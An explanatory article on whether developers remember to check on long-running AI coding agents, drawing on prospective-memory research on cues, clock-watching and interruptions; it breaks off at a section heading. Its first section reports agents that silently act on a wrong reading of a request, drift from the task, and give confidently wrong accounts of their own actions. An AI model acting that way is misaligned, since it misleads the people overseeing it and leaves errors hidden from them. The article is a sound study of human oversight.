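# Can people reliably remember to check on long-running AI agents they launched?

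## What must a person remember after launching an agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a company's database, to carry out a task in many steps without an instruction for each one. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used agents for programming. A developer describes a change in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits them, runs tests and edits again until the work seems complete. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about supervising such tools. They used a similar definition, which excludes software that only completes the code a person is typing.

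A long-running agent works long enough for the person who launched it to turn to something else. According to *Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the task may go on for minutes or hours while its user gives it a few seconds of attention at a time. It may also be one of many. *Project Progress Desk* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a workspace with 36 projects, ten of them stuck or waiting for a decision. A person stays in charge of such work by checking, which means looking at a running agent to decide whether to let it continue, correct it or stop it.

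Suppose a developer tells an agent at 4 pm to clean up a file of customer records and then rebuild the company's monthly reports from it. The job should take two hours. She plans to check on it at 5, when the records should be ready and the reports not yet begun. At 4:30 she joins a meeting while the agent keeps working. She only has to remember to do one thing at one time, but she may not think of it at 5 while she is still in the meeting.

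### Remembering to act later

Psychologists call this prospective memory, which means remembering to carry out an intended action later without being told when the time has come. The lack of a prompt matters most. A question about the capital of Peru prompts a person to search their memory, but nobody prompts the developer to check the agent at 5. In *Remembrance of Things Future*, a review of the field from NASA's Ames Research Center, Dismukes describes the difficulty as having to "remember to remember".

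People seldom forget what they planned to do. According to Dismukes, participants in the standard laboratory experiments can easily recall afterwards what they were supposed to do and when, even though they failed to do it on some or many trials. If a colleague asked the developer at 6 whether she had planned to check on the agent, she would very likely know at once that she had.

Dismukes divides the process into three stages:

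1. **Forming the intention** (psychologists say "encoding"). At 4 pm the developer settles what she will do and, at least roughly, under what conditions. The conditions create a window of opportunity, which can be wide, like returning a library book by the end of the month, or narrow. Hers opens at 5 and closes when the agent starts building reports on whatever the records have become.
2. **Retention.** From 4 to 5 she is busy with other things. The work that occupies a person between forming an intention and acting on it is the ongoing task, and here it is mostly the meeting. It takes up her attention, so the plan to look does not stay in her awareness.
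3. **Retrieval.** The intention has to return to awareness, and it has to do so inside the window. If it returns at a quarter past six, in the corridor, she has a missed check: one that she intended to make and did not make in time because she forgot.

A cue is anything a person perceives or thinks of that brings a stored intention back to mind, such as the clock on the meeting-room wall or a colleague happening to mention customer records. Researchers disagree about how much people need to watch for cues to be reminded by them.

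The research mainly distinguishes two kinds of intention. An event-based intention is one to act when something happens; Dismukes's example is giving a friend a message the next time you see her. A time-based intention is one to act at a set time or after a set interval, such as taking cookies out of the oven in 20 minutes. Seeing the friend is itself a cue, but the developer in her meeting will notice no change at 5 pm unless she looks at a clock, and she has to remember to do that at about the right moment. At 4 pm she could set an alarm for 5, which would turn 5 pm into an event. The alarm would be a reminder, meaning a cue that a person or machine arranges in advance to bring an intention back to mind.

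Researchers disagree about how much the term "prospective memory" should cover. The psychologists Kvavilashvili and Ellis argued in 1996 that it should apply only when a person has formed an explicit, one-off intention. According to Dismukes, this would exclude most routine duties, failures to switch attention between concurrent tasks, and interrupted tasks that nobody resumes. It would also exclude habit capture, in which a person follows a familiar routine instead of doing the different thing they intended. Dismukes prefers to include all of these because people who slip in any of these ways think of themselves as having forgotten.

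The wide reading suits agents better because not every check is explicit and one-off like the 5 pm look. A developer who goes through her agents every morning relies on a routine, and one who writes code while three agents run has to keep switching attention. All of these cases still require an intention to check, so someone who launched an agent and never thought of looking before it finished has not forgotten anything.

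### What a running agent sends its user

Agents send messages, which can bring the developer back even if she forgets to check. Google Cloud, Google's computing service for businesses, lists the states an agent's task can be in. A task may be working, completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, or it may be "input required", which means it is waiting for information. What the developer still has to remember depends on which messages reach her.

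| What the agent sends | In the 4 pm example | What is left for the developer to remember |
|---|---|---|
| A finished message | The reports are ready, at about 6 | To review them when the message arrives |
| A question | Which of two addresses is the current one? | To answer when the question arrives |
| A permission request | May the agent overwrite the original file? | To approve or refuse when the request arrives |
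| An error | The database rejects the agent's password | To fix the problem when the error arrives |
| Nothing | The agent is still working, rightly or wrongly | To look at 5, with no prompt |

Each of the first four turns the check into an event-based intention, with the message as the event. The message is an unusually good cue because it names the task and often the action too. By Dismukes's definition, a message that the developer notices almost takes the task out of prospective memory, because something external has prompted her to act. She may still miss the message because she muted her laptop for the meeting, or she may see the question and decide to answer it later, which creates a new intention that she can forget.

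The last row, "Working", is troublesome because it covers both an agent that is doing well and one that took a wrong turn at ten past four. The second has no separate state because an agent can report only a problem it has detected. The developer's own instruction could easily lead to such a mistake. *ClarEval* (2026), which tests whether coding agents ask about ambiguous instructions, includes the case of an agent that takes "clean up" to mean deleting every row with a missing value, and goes ahead without asking. *ClarEval* calls this a "silent failure", the most common way agents mishandled an ambiguity when they had a single instruction to go on. If the developer's agent reads her words the same way, it will delete every customer without a telephone number from the file. She will see no error, because no tool has failed, and no question, because the agent has already settled on an interpretation.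 At 6 the agent will tell her it has finished, but its reports will leave out the deleted customers.

Other work on coding agents describes the same gap. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for choosing which questions an agent should ask, is based on the observation that code can be correct under the agent's reading of a request and still not do what the user wanted. *Wink* (2026), a system for getting coding agents back on course, lists misbehaviours that include drifting from the specified task, repeating steps in a loop, and carrying on after a tool has failed. Any of these problems can occur without producing a message.

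Newer models have not closed the gap. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web browser tasks. Simulated users of different ages and backgrounds reworded each task, and the agent could ask them up to five questions. Completion fell by 36% compared with the original wording. In 59.9% of the cases that lost points, the agent had acted on what the user asked for and still got it wrong. The agents asked 609 questions, but only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out. Real users may word their requests better or worse than simulated ones, so the percentages may not carry over to an office. Still, the results make it hard to assume that an agent will ask when it has misunderstood.

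Still, a silent agent is probably doing fine. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, found that 87.5% of sessions had a success rating of 50 or more. The researchers also read the 50 worst sessions, rated from 2 to 15, and found that work entirely unrelated to the request was among the most common failures. A developer in a meeting can't tell that kind of failure from normal progress. The agent's own account may not help either. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 estimated that the agent's account of its actions was wrong about 10% of the time, and added, "It is very confident, so you don't get to know." If the agent has gone wrong, the 4 pm developer has only the time-based intention she formed when she pressed the key to bring her back before the reports are finished.

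### Forgetting to look, deciding not to look, and looking without noticing

Suppose a record of the developer's screen shows that she didn't look at the agent between 4 and 6. She may have forgotten, or she may have remembered it at 5 and decided not to check, because she thought the meeting mattered more or because the agent had done the same job well ten times before. That decision may have been sensible, but the record would look the same either way. The difference is whether she still meant to look. If she decided at 5 to check after the current agenda item and the thought never returned, she forgot.

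Deciding not to look is common. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never went out of their way to read its reasoning. The researchers suspect this was because the developers assigned small tasks that finished quickly, so reviewing the result seemed enough. That reason is weaker for a two-hour job. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar among 12 regular users of AI, who checked more or less closely depending on the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the system. One of them knew the checking was not thorough enough and said, "I do not think it is an awareness problem."

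A person can also remember to check on an agent and still miss a problem. The developer opens her laptop at 5, sees a neat progress summary, and goes back to the meeting reassured. Dissanayake and colleagues tested this kind of lapse with 36 people who wrote Python programs with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code was correct, some visibly failed the supplied checks, and some contained an error that the checks did not catch. Participants had been warned that the checks covered only basic functions. They readily identified the visible failures. Of 71 tasks with a hidden error and a usable result, they left the error unresolved in 43, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that the program met all its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Forgetting to come back cannot explain this result, because participants were sitting in front of the code with nothing else to do.

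The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A reminder at 5 helps the developer who forgot to check. It does little for one who has decided that the agent can manage, and it only prompts another glance from one who will look at the summary and miss the deleted customers. An automatic expiry, which stops a process at a set time unless someone renews it, would halt the agent whether she had forgotten or had chosen to stay in the meeting, but it also fails if she renews without noticing anything wrong. The main subject here is forgetting to look, but the other two failures limit how much remembering can help.

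Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able to monitor the system's operation and detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which is closely related to looking without noticing. The article has no similar provision about forgetting to look. As of December 2026, it does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July amendment, sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws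 in Annex I. An agent that tidies customer records for a monthly report would probably fall outside both groups.

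## How do people remember to do something later, and how often do they fail?

Much of what psychologists know about forgotten intentions comes from a laboratory task that Einstein and McDaniel published in 1990. Dismukes credits it with opening up the field, because it allowed researchers to produce the failure repeatedly and count it. A typical session runs like this:

1. The participant gets an ongoing task, such as rating how pleasant each word on a screen is.
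2. The experimenter adds an instruction: whenever the word "dog" appears, press a particular key.
3. Five to ten minutes go by without a "dog".
4. "Dog" appears among the other words. Nobody mentions the key, and the participant either presses it or rates the word and moves on.
5. The word comes up several more times, from less than a minute to several minutes apart, which gives each participant a proportion of hits and misses.

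This is about as simple as an event-based intention gets, and people still miss some of the dogs. Researchers have learned which cues remind people of an intention and which go unnoticed by changing one element of the task at a time.

### What makes a cue work

Cues work better when they are already linked to the intended action. Participants who have to say a certain word when they see "church" remember much more often if the word is "steeple" than if it is "sauce". Cues also work better when they stand out, like a word in capitals among lower-case words, or a rare word such as "monad".

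Whether people remember also depends on what they are doing when the cue appears. In a study by Maylor, participants named famous people in photographs. Some also had to press a key whenever the person's name was John, and others whenever a man had a pipe. The John group remembered to press the key more often, presumably because naming faces requires thinking about names but not looking for pipes. Psychologists call a cue "focal" if the ongoing task already draws attention to it, as with the name John, and "nonfocal" if it does not.

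Researchers disagree about what happens in a person's mind before the cue arrives. According to one account, retrieval is spontaneous. The person thinks about other things until the cue appears, and its link to the intention in memory brings the intention back with little or no effort. Reese and Cherry interrupted people during a task to ask what they were thinking about. Participants rarely mentioned the intention, and those who did were no more likely to carry it out. Dividing people's attention also does little to impair their remembering if the cue is striking or closely tied to the action.

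Rebekah Smith and her colleagues argue that remembering to do something later always takes some attention. They think the intention can come back only while a person stays ready for the cue. To test this, they had people decide whether strings of letters were real words, and asked them to respond differently to a few particular words. On trials where none of those words appeared, people took a fraction of a second longer if they were holding an intention, so the intention was using attention even when there was nothing to act on.

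McDaniel and Einstein proposed in 2000 that people rely on spontaneous retrieval when the cue is good enough and watch for the cue when it is not. Loft and Yeo tested this "multiprocess" view using natural drifts in attention. They judged from the speed of people's answers just before a cue whether those people had stopped watching for it. People who had stopped watching missed more cues when the cue "mouth" was paired with the response "table", but not when it was paired with "wash". Kliegel and colleagues similarly found that stressing the importance of the intention generally slowed the ongoing task but improved remembering only when the cue was nonfocal.

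Brain imaging supports the same conclusion. *Neural Mechanisms of Time-Based Prospective Memory* (Oksanen, Waldum and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier scanning study in which a nonfocal cue went with continuous activity in the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the very front of the brain, while a focal cue produced only a brief burst when it appeared. Dismukes had argued for spontaneous retrieval, but he judged that most of the evidence favoured the multiprocess view and that the dispute was still open. He also asked whether anyone could maintain Smith's state of readiness for days while moving from one task to another.

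Rose, Doolen and O'Rear (2023), in *They Forgot Their "Baby"?!*, tested memory under conditions closer to everyday life. They took the phones of 192 students who had come to the laboratory for unrelated experiments, and checked whether the students asked for them back on the way out. The experiments lasted between 5 minutes and more than three hours. If remembering depends on constant readiness, students in the longer experiments should have forgotten more often, but they didn't. Telling students explicitly to remember the phone didn't help either. Between 60% and 70% said the intention had "popped into mind". The experiments averaged 49 minutes, so few students can have waited for hours, and people can't always tell what reminded them. Still, the results fit spontaneous retrieval better than constant readiness.

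### Watching the clock

A developer who plans to look at her agent at 5 pm has no cue to wait for. To study this kind of intention, Harris and Wilkins (1982) showed people a two-hour film and asked them to hold up a card every three or nine minutes. The clock was behind them, so the researchers could see each time they turned to check it. People checked more often as the time to hold up a card approached.

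Harris and Wilkins called their explanation the Test-Wait-Test-Exit model. In the developer's case, she glances at the clock at 4:35 (test), sees it is too early and goes back to the meeting (wait). She looks again at 4:50 and once more at 5 (test), when she opens her laptop and stops checking the time (exit). She uses the early looks to judge roughly how long she can ignore the clock.

Later experiments have repeatedly found the same J-shaped pattern, with few checks at first and a steep rise near the end. In 1985, however, Ceci and Bronfenbrenner found a U-shaped pattern when they asked children to take cupcakes out of an oven or recharge batteries after 30 minutes. The children played a video game while they waited, and looked at the clock often in the first five minutes, then rarely, then often again near the end. Ceci and Bronfenbrenner thought the early checks helped the children calibrate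 their sense of time so they could then play without looking at the clock.

Kvavilashvili and Fisher point out in *Is Time-Based Prospective Remembering Mediated by Self-Initiated Rehearsals?* that the model describes people's clock checks but doesn't explain what prompts them. Wilkins proposed one possible explanation in 1979, which is chance. A person's thoughts wander from topic to topic, and the person remembers the intention if those thoughts happen to pass close to it near the right time. About a third of the people in the film experiment did say that something in the film, such as a shot of an airport clock, had reminded them.

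Oksanen and colleagues scanned people's brains for signs of continuous monitoring while they did a demanding memory task. The participants also had to press a button after three or four minutes, and could call up a hidden clock to check the time. In the 20 people whose results are reported, the researchers found no continuous activity connected with the intention to press the button. Activity in the anterior prefrontal cortex rose shortly before each look at the clock, then fell. A study of 20 people could easily miss a weak signal, but the result suggests that people stop keeping a time-based intention in mind between looks at the clock, even when they have only minutes to wait.

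In the film experiment and a later one by McDaniel and colleagues, some people failed to respond at the right time even though they had checked the clock only seconds before. Performance also dropped slightly when Einstein and colleagues made people wait five seconds between remembering and acting, but waits of 15 or 40 seconds did not lower it further. A developer who remembers her agent at 5 but lets a colleague finish a sentence first therefore runs a small risk of forgetting to check it.

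Airline pilots face a task much like hers. If one fuel tank is fuller than the other, they run both engines from the fuller tank until the two are level. They know only roughly how many minutes this will take, and they have to keep glancing at the gauges while they do other work. Pilots have told Dismukes and his colleagues that they become absorbed in the other work and forget to monitor the fuel adequately.

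### When each look has a price

In most of these experiments, participants lose nothing by looking at the clock, whereas a developer who checks on an agent has to take her mind off the meeting and may seem rude. Laera, Brummer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of charging people for each look in *The cost of monitoring in time-based prospective memory*. Their 206 participants, all adults under 36, sorted letter strings into words and non-words for about ten minutes. They also had to press a key every two minutes, to within six seconds, and could check a clock at any time. One group did this with no points at stake. Another started with 100 points, which they knew would become money, and lost 10 for every miss. A third group lost 10 for every miss and 2.5 for every look, so four looks cost as much as a miss.

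| Group | Clock checks per person | Share of checks in the last 30 seconds | Key presses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charges | 32 | 46% | 9% |
| Charge for misses | 32 | 50% | 5% |
| Charge for misses and for checks | 15 | 58% | 16% |

People who lost points for each look made a larger share of their looks in the last half-minute, but this did not make up for looking half as often. Taking points away only for misses did not make people look more. Some of the third group's misses may have been wrong guesses rather than forgetting, since a person could save 2.5 points by guessing the time instead of looking.

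In *Incentives and practice improve prospective memory performance in older adults*, Menéndez-Granda, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) paid one group of people aged 60 to 80 half a Swiss franc for each intention they remembered, and took half a franc from another group for each one they missed. The two groups were equally accurate, but every participant had money at stake, so the experiment cannot show whether payment helps at all. Among those who had to press a key every minute, the ones who checked the clock more often did much better (a correlation of 0.65), though this may be because careful people both check more and remember more.

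### Events in another room

People usually do better with event-based intentions than with time-based ones. Loft, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Poorer event-based compared to time-based prospective memory*, found the opposite when they moved the event out of sight. Their 79 participants added up household bills in an on-screen office while messages on an on-screen phone gave them chores in other rooms. Some chores had a set time, such as stirring the soup in eight minutes. Others depended on an event, such as emptying the washing machine when its light turned purple, and participants could see the light only if they opened the bathroom.

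They did 77% of the timed chores correctly and 65% of those triggered by an event. The same people also took a standard clinical test, in which the examiner produces each cue in front of them, for example by holding up a red pen. On that test they scored 95% on event-based tasks and 78% on timed ones. In a second experiment with 45 people, just over half of them aged 65 or more, participants again did better on the timed chores but worse on the timed tasks in the clinical test. The older participants managed only 32% of the timed chores and 22% of the event-based ones.

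Loft and colleagues argue that when an event happens in another room, people have to remember both what to do when the light turns purple and to keep visiting the bathroom, without knowing when the change will come. The scoring was strict, since participants had only 20 seconds to respond to the light and real laundry can wait for hours. But the explanation doesn't depend on that time limit, and it applies directly to agents. An agent's question that pops up over the slides a developer is presenting is like the red pen, while one that appears in a window underneath them is like the purple light, because she will see it only if she remembers to look there.

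### Remembering at work and at home

In *What brings intentions to mind?*, Sellen, Louie and colleagues tracked people in their own office in the 1990s with electronic badges that recorded where they were each time they pressed a button. According to Dismukes, participants had to press the button three times whenever they entered a shared area called the commons during one week, and at set times of day during another. In both weeks, they pressed it once whenever they merely thought of the task.

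Before people succeeded in the commons task, their single presses became more frequent as they approached the room, especially in the last 30 seconds. Before they failed, there was no such rise, but single presses often increased just after they left the room. People also thought of the intention more in stairwells and corridors than elsewhere, probably because walking leaves the mind free. A developer who remembers her agent in the corridor after a meeting fits this pattern. People did worse with the set times than with the room, although they thought about the set times more often.

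In three studies with a much longer wait, Kvavilashvili and Fisher asked people to telephone the experimenter at an agreed time seven days later. Participants could not use calendars, notes or other people as reminders, and they kept a diary of each time the call came to mind. Across the three studies, all but three of the 128 people with a set time in the analysis called on the day.

But many of the calls were late. Across the three studies, 43 of the 128 people (34%) called more than ten minutes late or not at all, including 27 (21%) who called more than an hour late or not at all. The latest call in the first study came eight hours after the agreed time. Most late callers admitted that they had forgotten, though a few had slept in or had remembered but been unable to phone. In the third study, another 20 people had to call when they received a particular text message. Sixteen called within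 ten minutes of seeing it, and the other four gave reasons other than forgetting for the delay.

The diaries also help explain what triggers the "tests" in Harris and Wilkins's model. On average, people thought of the call 8 to 12 times during the week, and 6% to 15% of those thoughts arose while they were deliberately planning. The rest came from chance cues, such as seeing a phone, or from nothing they could identify. In the first study, people who called on time had recorded about twice as many thoughts as those who called late, and only the punctual callers thought of the call more often on the last day. Kvavilashvili and Fisher suggest that an intention stays slightly active below awareness and surfaces now and then. Keeping a diary about the call may well have helped the intention surface, in which case people without a diary would do worse.

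### Workload, importance and delay

Prospective memory usually gets worse when the ongoing task becomes harder or faster, or when people have to do two things at once. According to Dismukes, Marsh and Hicks found that remembering got worse when the ongoing task required planning and control of attention, but not when it only required people to hold words or images in mind. But when Loft and colleagues took away the calculator for half of the bill-paying, people slowed down considerably and still remembered as many chores. Loft and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been more absorbing, or that the harder one was still not hard enough to have an effect.

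The evidence is mixed on whether people remember a task better when it is important. Students in the phone experiment forgot an activity tracker, which mattered only to the experimenter, 10% to 13% more often than their own phones. Kvavilashvili and Fisher told half the participants in their second study that calling more than ten minutes late would make their week's diary worthless, but this warning had no effect on punctuality. In a study by Meacham and Singer, people who received money for posting cards back on the right dates did so more reliably, but more of them also used calendars and other reminders. Caring about a task may help mostly because it leads people to set up a reminder.

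Fakour Manavi, Loprinzi and Smith (2026), in *Temporal dynamics*, pooled 93 comparisons from 22 studies of time-based intentions and found that people did better after shorter waits. The average difference was 0.67 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.09). If scores follow a bell curve, about three in four people with the shorter wait would do better than the average person with the longer one.

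The studies vary a great deal, and they define "short" and "long" differently. Five minutes was the longest wait in one study and the shortest in another, in which Nigro and colleagues asked children to remind an adult to make a phone call. Eleven of 20 did so on time after five minutes, and only one child did after ten. Park and colleagues found that people did better when they had to respond every minute than every two minutes, but those responding every minute also got twice as much practice. In a study of people with head injuries, both the patients and the healthy comparison group did better after 45 minutes than after 10. Fakour Manavi and colleagues also found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, although correcting for this did not change their estimate.

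Delay seems to matter less when an event provides the cue. Dismukes cites experiments that found no difference in how well people remembered after 4 and 20 minutes, or after 15 and 30. In another, people remembered to give a message to a second experimenter equally well after ten minutes, two days and two weeks. Spontaneous retrieval would predict this, since seeing the experimenter can bring the message to mind however long the delay.

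### How often people fail

Failure rates vary, so the table gives the share of intentions that people missed in each of the main studies, how long they had to wait, and how punctual they had to be.

| Task | Wait | Counted as on time | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical test, cue shown by the examiner (Loft and colleagues) | 2 or 15 minutes | Within 1 or 2 minutes | 5% |
| Clinical test, set time (Loft and colleagues) | 2 or 15 minutes | Within 1 or 2 minutes | 22% |
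| Key press, free clock checks (Laera and colleagues) | 2 minutes | Within 6 seconds | 9% |
| Key press, charge for misses and checks (Laera and colleagues) | 2 minutes | Within 6 seconds | 16% |
| Household chores, set time (Loft and colleagues) | 3 to 9 minutes | Within 10 seconds | 23% |
| Household chores, cue in another room (Loft and colleagues) | 4 to 10 minutes | Within 20 seconds after the cue | 35% |
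| Telephone call, set time (Kvavilashvili and Fisher) | 7 days | Within 10 minutes | 26% to 47% |
| Telephone call after a text message (Kvavilashvili and Fisher) | 7 days | Within 10 minutes | 20%, none by forgetting |

The figures for the clinical test and the chores come from the first experiment, in which most participants were young. Rose and colleagues also cite estimates that failures of prospective memory make up 50% to 80% of the memory failures people notice in everyday life. Because these estimates are shares of all lapses, they don't measure how often a given intention fails.

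None of these waits is like the developer's. Fakour Manavi and colleagues list 14 studies of healthy people. Eight used waits of 15 minutes or less, one used waits of up to an hour, and five used waits of one day to four weeks. Two of those five also used a 20-minute wait. The clinical test that many researchers use with patients compares waits of 2 and 15 minutes. The tables of the largest review of the question include no study with a wait between one hour and one day, the range that would cover an agent running for an afternoon.

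Kvavilashvili and Fisher doubt that experiments lasting minutes can stand in for delays of hours, because someone who has to act every two minutes may never stop thinking about the task. The experiment would then measure how well people judge time, not whether they remember. Over a whole afternoon, the developer has to forget about the agent for long stretches, and whether she thinks of it again depends more on chance. But she has some advantages over people in a laboratory. Checking ten minutes early or late may do no harm, and she can set an alarm. She will also probably walk down a corridor at some point, which could remind her of the agent.

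The findings about cues probably carry over best to checking on agents, because a message that appears in front of someone can remind them however long they have waited. The percentages are much less likely to carry over. The telephone studies are the closest match for a single check some hours away with no reminder, since people in them had to remember a one-off task while going about their daily lives. Their results suggest that the risk of missing the check is roughly one in three if the developer has to look within ten minutes of 5 pm, and one in five if she can leave it until 6. Both figures are only a rough guide for a wait of a few hours, because the people studied waited a week and kept a diary about what they were trying to remember.

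## What happens to the intention when other work interrupts?

At 5 pm the developer remembers her agent and opens her laptop. Before the progress page loads, the chair of the meeting asks her a question. She answers it, the discussion moves on, and she closes the laptop without looking. She remembered the check on time but still missed it, because after the interruption she had to remember to go back to it.

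Someone interrupted after launching an agent probably never told themselves to go back to it. Dismukes and Nowinski argue in *Prospective Memory, Concurrent Task Management, and Pilot Error* that interruptions often take over so quickly that people form no explicit intention to resume. The intention is only implicit in the plan they had already started, and they haven't thought about when they will resume or what might remind them. Even people who do think about it may get no further than "when this is over", and the end of an interruption is rarely a single thing they can see or hear. Dismukes describes a hospital technician who was about to add the last ingredient, sodium chloride, to an intravenous drip when a colleague called for help. When he returned a few minutes later, he left out the sodium chloride, and the patient who received the drip developed a severe sodium deficiency.

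Other work can also make people forget an intention they formed explicitly. In 1991 a controller at Los Angeles airport told a small airliner to wait on a runway while she cleared other aircraft to cross the far end. One of those was on the wrong radio frequency, which caused delays. She forgot the waiting aircraft and cleared another to land on the same runway, and more than 30 people died in the collision. Like someone who has launched an agent, she had turned to other work while something still needed a decision from her.

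### How a goal fades

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, give a formula for how quickly an unattended goal fades. They treat a goal as an ordinary memory that competes with others. Each has an activation, a number that represents how easily it comes to mind, and the most active goal directs what the person does. The activation m is approximately

m = ln(n / √T)

where n is how many times the person has brought the goal to mind, T is its age in seconds, and ln is the natural logarithm. The model assumes that a person who concentrates on a new goal can bring it to mind ten times a second. One second of concentration at launch therefore gives n = 10. If the developer then never thinks of the agent again, the formula gives these values:

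| Time since launch | Activation when n = 10 | Value of n needed for an activation of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.3 | 1 |
| 100 seconds | 0 | 10 |
| 30 minutes | −1.4 | 42 |
| 1 hour | −1.8 | 60 |
| 2 hours | −2.1 | 85 |
| 10,000 seconds (2 hours 47 minutes) | −2.3 | 100 |

The model's retrieval threshold is zero. When a goal's activation is below that, the person can't recall it unless something, such as a cue, raises the activation. The developer's goal reaches zero less than two minutes after launch, well before her meeting starts. It loses as much activation in the first 100 seconds as in the next two and three-quarter hours. The model therefore predicts that she will need a cue whether she leaves the agent alone for an hour or all afternoon, and that the agent will be only slightly harder to remember after the longer gap.

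The short formula doesn't show how much a recent thought helps. The full version, given in *Preemptive Strategies for Overcoming the Forgetting of Goals* (Li and Laird, 2013), counts each occasion separately and gives recent ones more weight. With the usual rate of decay, an occasion t seconds ago contributes 1/√t, and activation is the logarithm of the total. An hour after launch, the ten original occasions contribute 0.17 in total. One more thought a minute ago contributes 0.13, which raises the activation from −1.8 to −1.2, still below the threshold.

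The goal of checking the agent also competes with everything else on the developer's mind. Altmann and Trafton call the expected activation of the strongest competitor the "interference level". If the meeting gives her a new goal every minute, and she concentrates on each for one second, their formula puts the interference level at about 0.4. At 5 pm, the activation of her goal to check the agent is more than two units below that.

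The model helps explain why an intention can disappear so soon after it was clear in someone's mind, and why a cue matters so much, but these numbers are not forecasts. Altmann and Trafton tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs and form a new goal about every seven seconds. Taken literally, the formula implies that six seconds of concentration at 4 pm would keep the intention to check the agent at the retrieval threshold until 5, which is hard to believe.

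According to Altmann and Trafton, a cue works only if the person links it to the goal before turning away and encounters it again when it is time to resume. It works better if it is linked to few other things. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) applied the model to Einstein and McDaniel's 1990 key-press task. Young adults remembered to press the key 28% of the time for a familiar word such as "rake" and 83% of the time for an unfamiliar one such as "sone". In the paper's simulation, a familiar word is linked to 15 other memories, which dilute its effect. By its formula, a cue with 15 links passes on up to 2.7 units less activation than a cue with one link, which is more than the developer's goal loses between 100 and 10,000 seconds. Her laptop is linked to nearly everything she does at work, so seeing it may do little to remind her of the agent.

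Some psychologists think intentions fade less than other memories. In experiments that Goschke and Kuhl began in 1993, people recognised words from a task they were about to perform faster than words from a task they had merely memorised. Altmann and Trafton reply that participants had two seconds to rehearse the task they were going to perform, which could explain the difference. According to Dismukes, nobody had tested the effect over more than 30 minutes. Kvavilashvili and Fisher's week-long telephone studies are harder for the model to explain, because between a quarter and a half of people's thoughts about the call had no apparent trigger. Those people may have overlooked a cue, but the model becomes difficult to disprove if any stray thought counts as a cue.

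The model has mostly helped explain why people are slow to resume a task. Dismukes suggests extending it to tasks that people never resume, which is closer to what happens when the developer closes her laptop.

### What a pause or a signal changes

Dodhia and Dismukes (2005), in *A Task Interrupted Becomes a Prospective Memory Task*, measured how often people fail to resume an interrupted task. Participants answered 20 blocks of 11 questions on subjects such as vocabulary and mathematics. In five of the blocks, a different set of questions suddenly replaced the one on the screen. Participants knew from the instructions and practice trials to finish the new set and then press a key to return to the old one, but nothing prompted them to do so. After the new set, the screen showed "Loading next section" for 2.5 seconds, as it did between all blocks, and then the next block began.

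Different groups saw different versions of the interruption. Dismukes and Nowinski give the results:

| Version | Interrupted blocks that people resumed |
|---|---|
| No help | 48% |
| Four-second reminder to return, at the start of the interruption | 65% |
| Four-second blank screen, at the start | 65% |
| "End of interruption" message for 2.5 seconds, at the end | 90% |
| Pause of 8 to 12 seconds with a countdown, at the end | 88% |

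People who failed to return could still describe the rule afterwards, so they remembered it but forgot to act on it. The written reminder worked no better than a blank screen shown for the same amount of time, which suggests that people mainly needed a moment before starting the new task. Altmann and Trafton had predicted this. They argue that people can use the "interruption lag", the time between an alert and the interruption (such as while a phone is ringing), to link the old task to a cue.

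Help at the end of the interruption made a bigger difference. *Interruptions create prospective memory tasks* (Dodhia and Dismukes, 2009) suggests, as one explanation, that new demands follow so closely that people have little chance to interpret whatever might remind them. A meeting has an obvious end, but it often leads straight into a conversation or another meeting. The experiment probably understates the problem for someone with an agent running, because participants had just practised returning to an interrupted task and had only one set of questions to get through first. It may also overstate the problem, because nothing in the next block showed that a task was unfinished, whereas a developer may find the agent's window still open.

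Longer interruptions also slow people down when they do return. *Interruption of the Tower of London Task* (Hodgetts and Jones, 2006) found that people solving a simple planning puzzle took longer to retrieve a goal when it had been suspended for longer or when the interruption was more complex. An absorbing half-hour may therefore disrupt an intention more than a dull one, which the short formula doesn't capture because it counts only time and repetitions. As little as 15 seconds on a new task can interfere with prospective memory, according to Finstad (2006).

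Breaks don't always make remembering worse. Dismukes cites an experiment by Hicks and colleagues in which people remembered more often if they had breaks while waiting, before any cue could appear. But Finstad and colleagues found that breaks during the period when a cue might appear made remembering worse. For the developer, a walk at 4:45 might help, while a distraction at 5 could make her miss the check.

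Studies of office work cover longer gaps. Mark, González and Harris (2005), in *No Task Left Behind?*, observed 24 information workers and found that they resumed about three-quarters of their interrupted work on the same day. They took 25 minutes on average to return to it, and usually worked on at least two other things first. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computer use of 27 people for two weeks. People took over two hours to return to more than a quarter of the tasks they suspended. These figures aren't rates of forgetting, because people may have put a task off deliberately or been waiting for someone else. But if the developer treats a check like other interrupted work, she could easily return after her agent has started on the reports.

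*Prospective Memory in Aviation and Everyday Settings* (Dismukes, 2007) describes a diary study that includes waits like hers. Eight people with training in psychology recorded 69 intentions, 28 of which they had to remember for one to 12 hours. Most of their plans were vague about when they would act and what would remind them, and they remembered the more specific ones somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.34). They had chosen a particular cue in 22 cases, but came across it in only 14 and remembered in only eight of those. About half of the successes came from a chance cue. Participants chose which intentions to record, so the study can't give a failure rate, but it shows that a planned cue can fail because the person doesn't come across it.

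### Absorption in the cockpit

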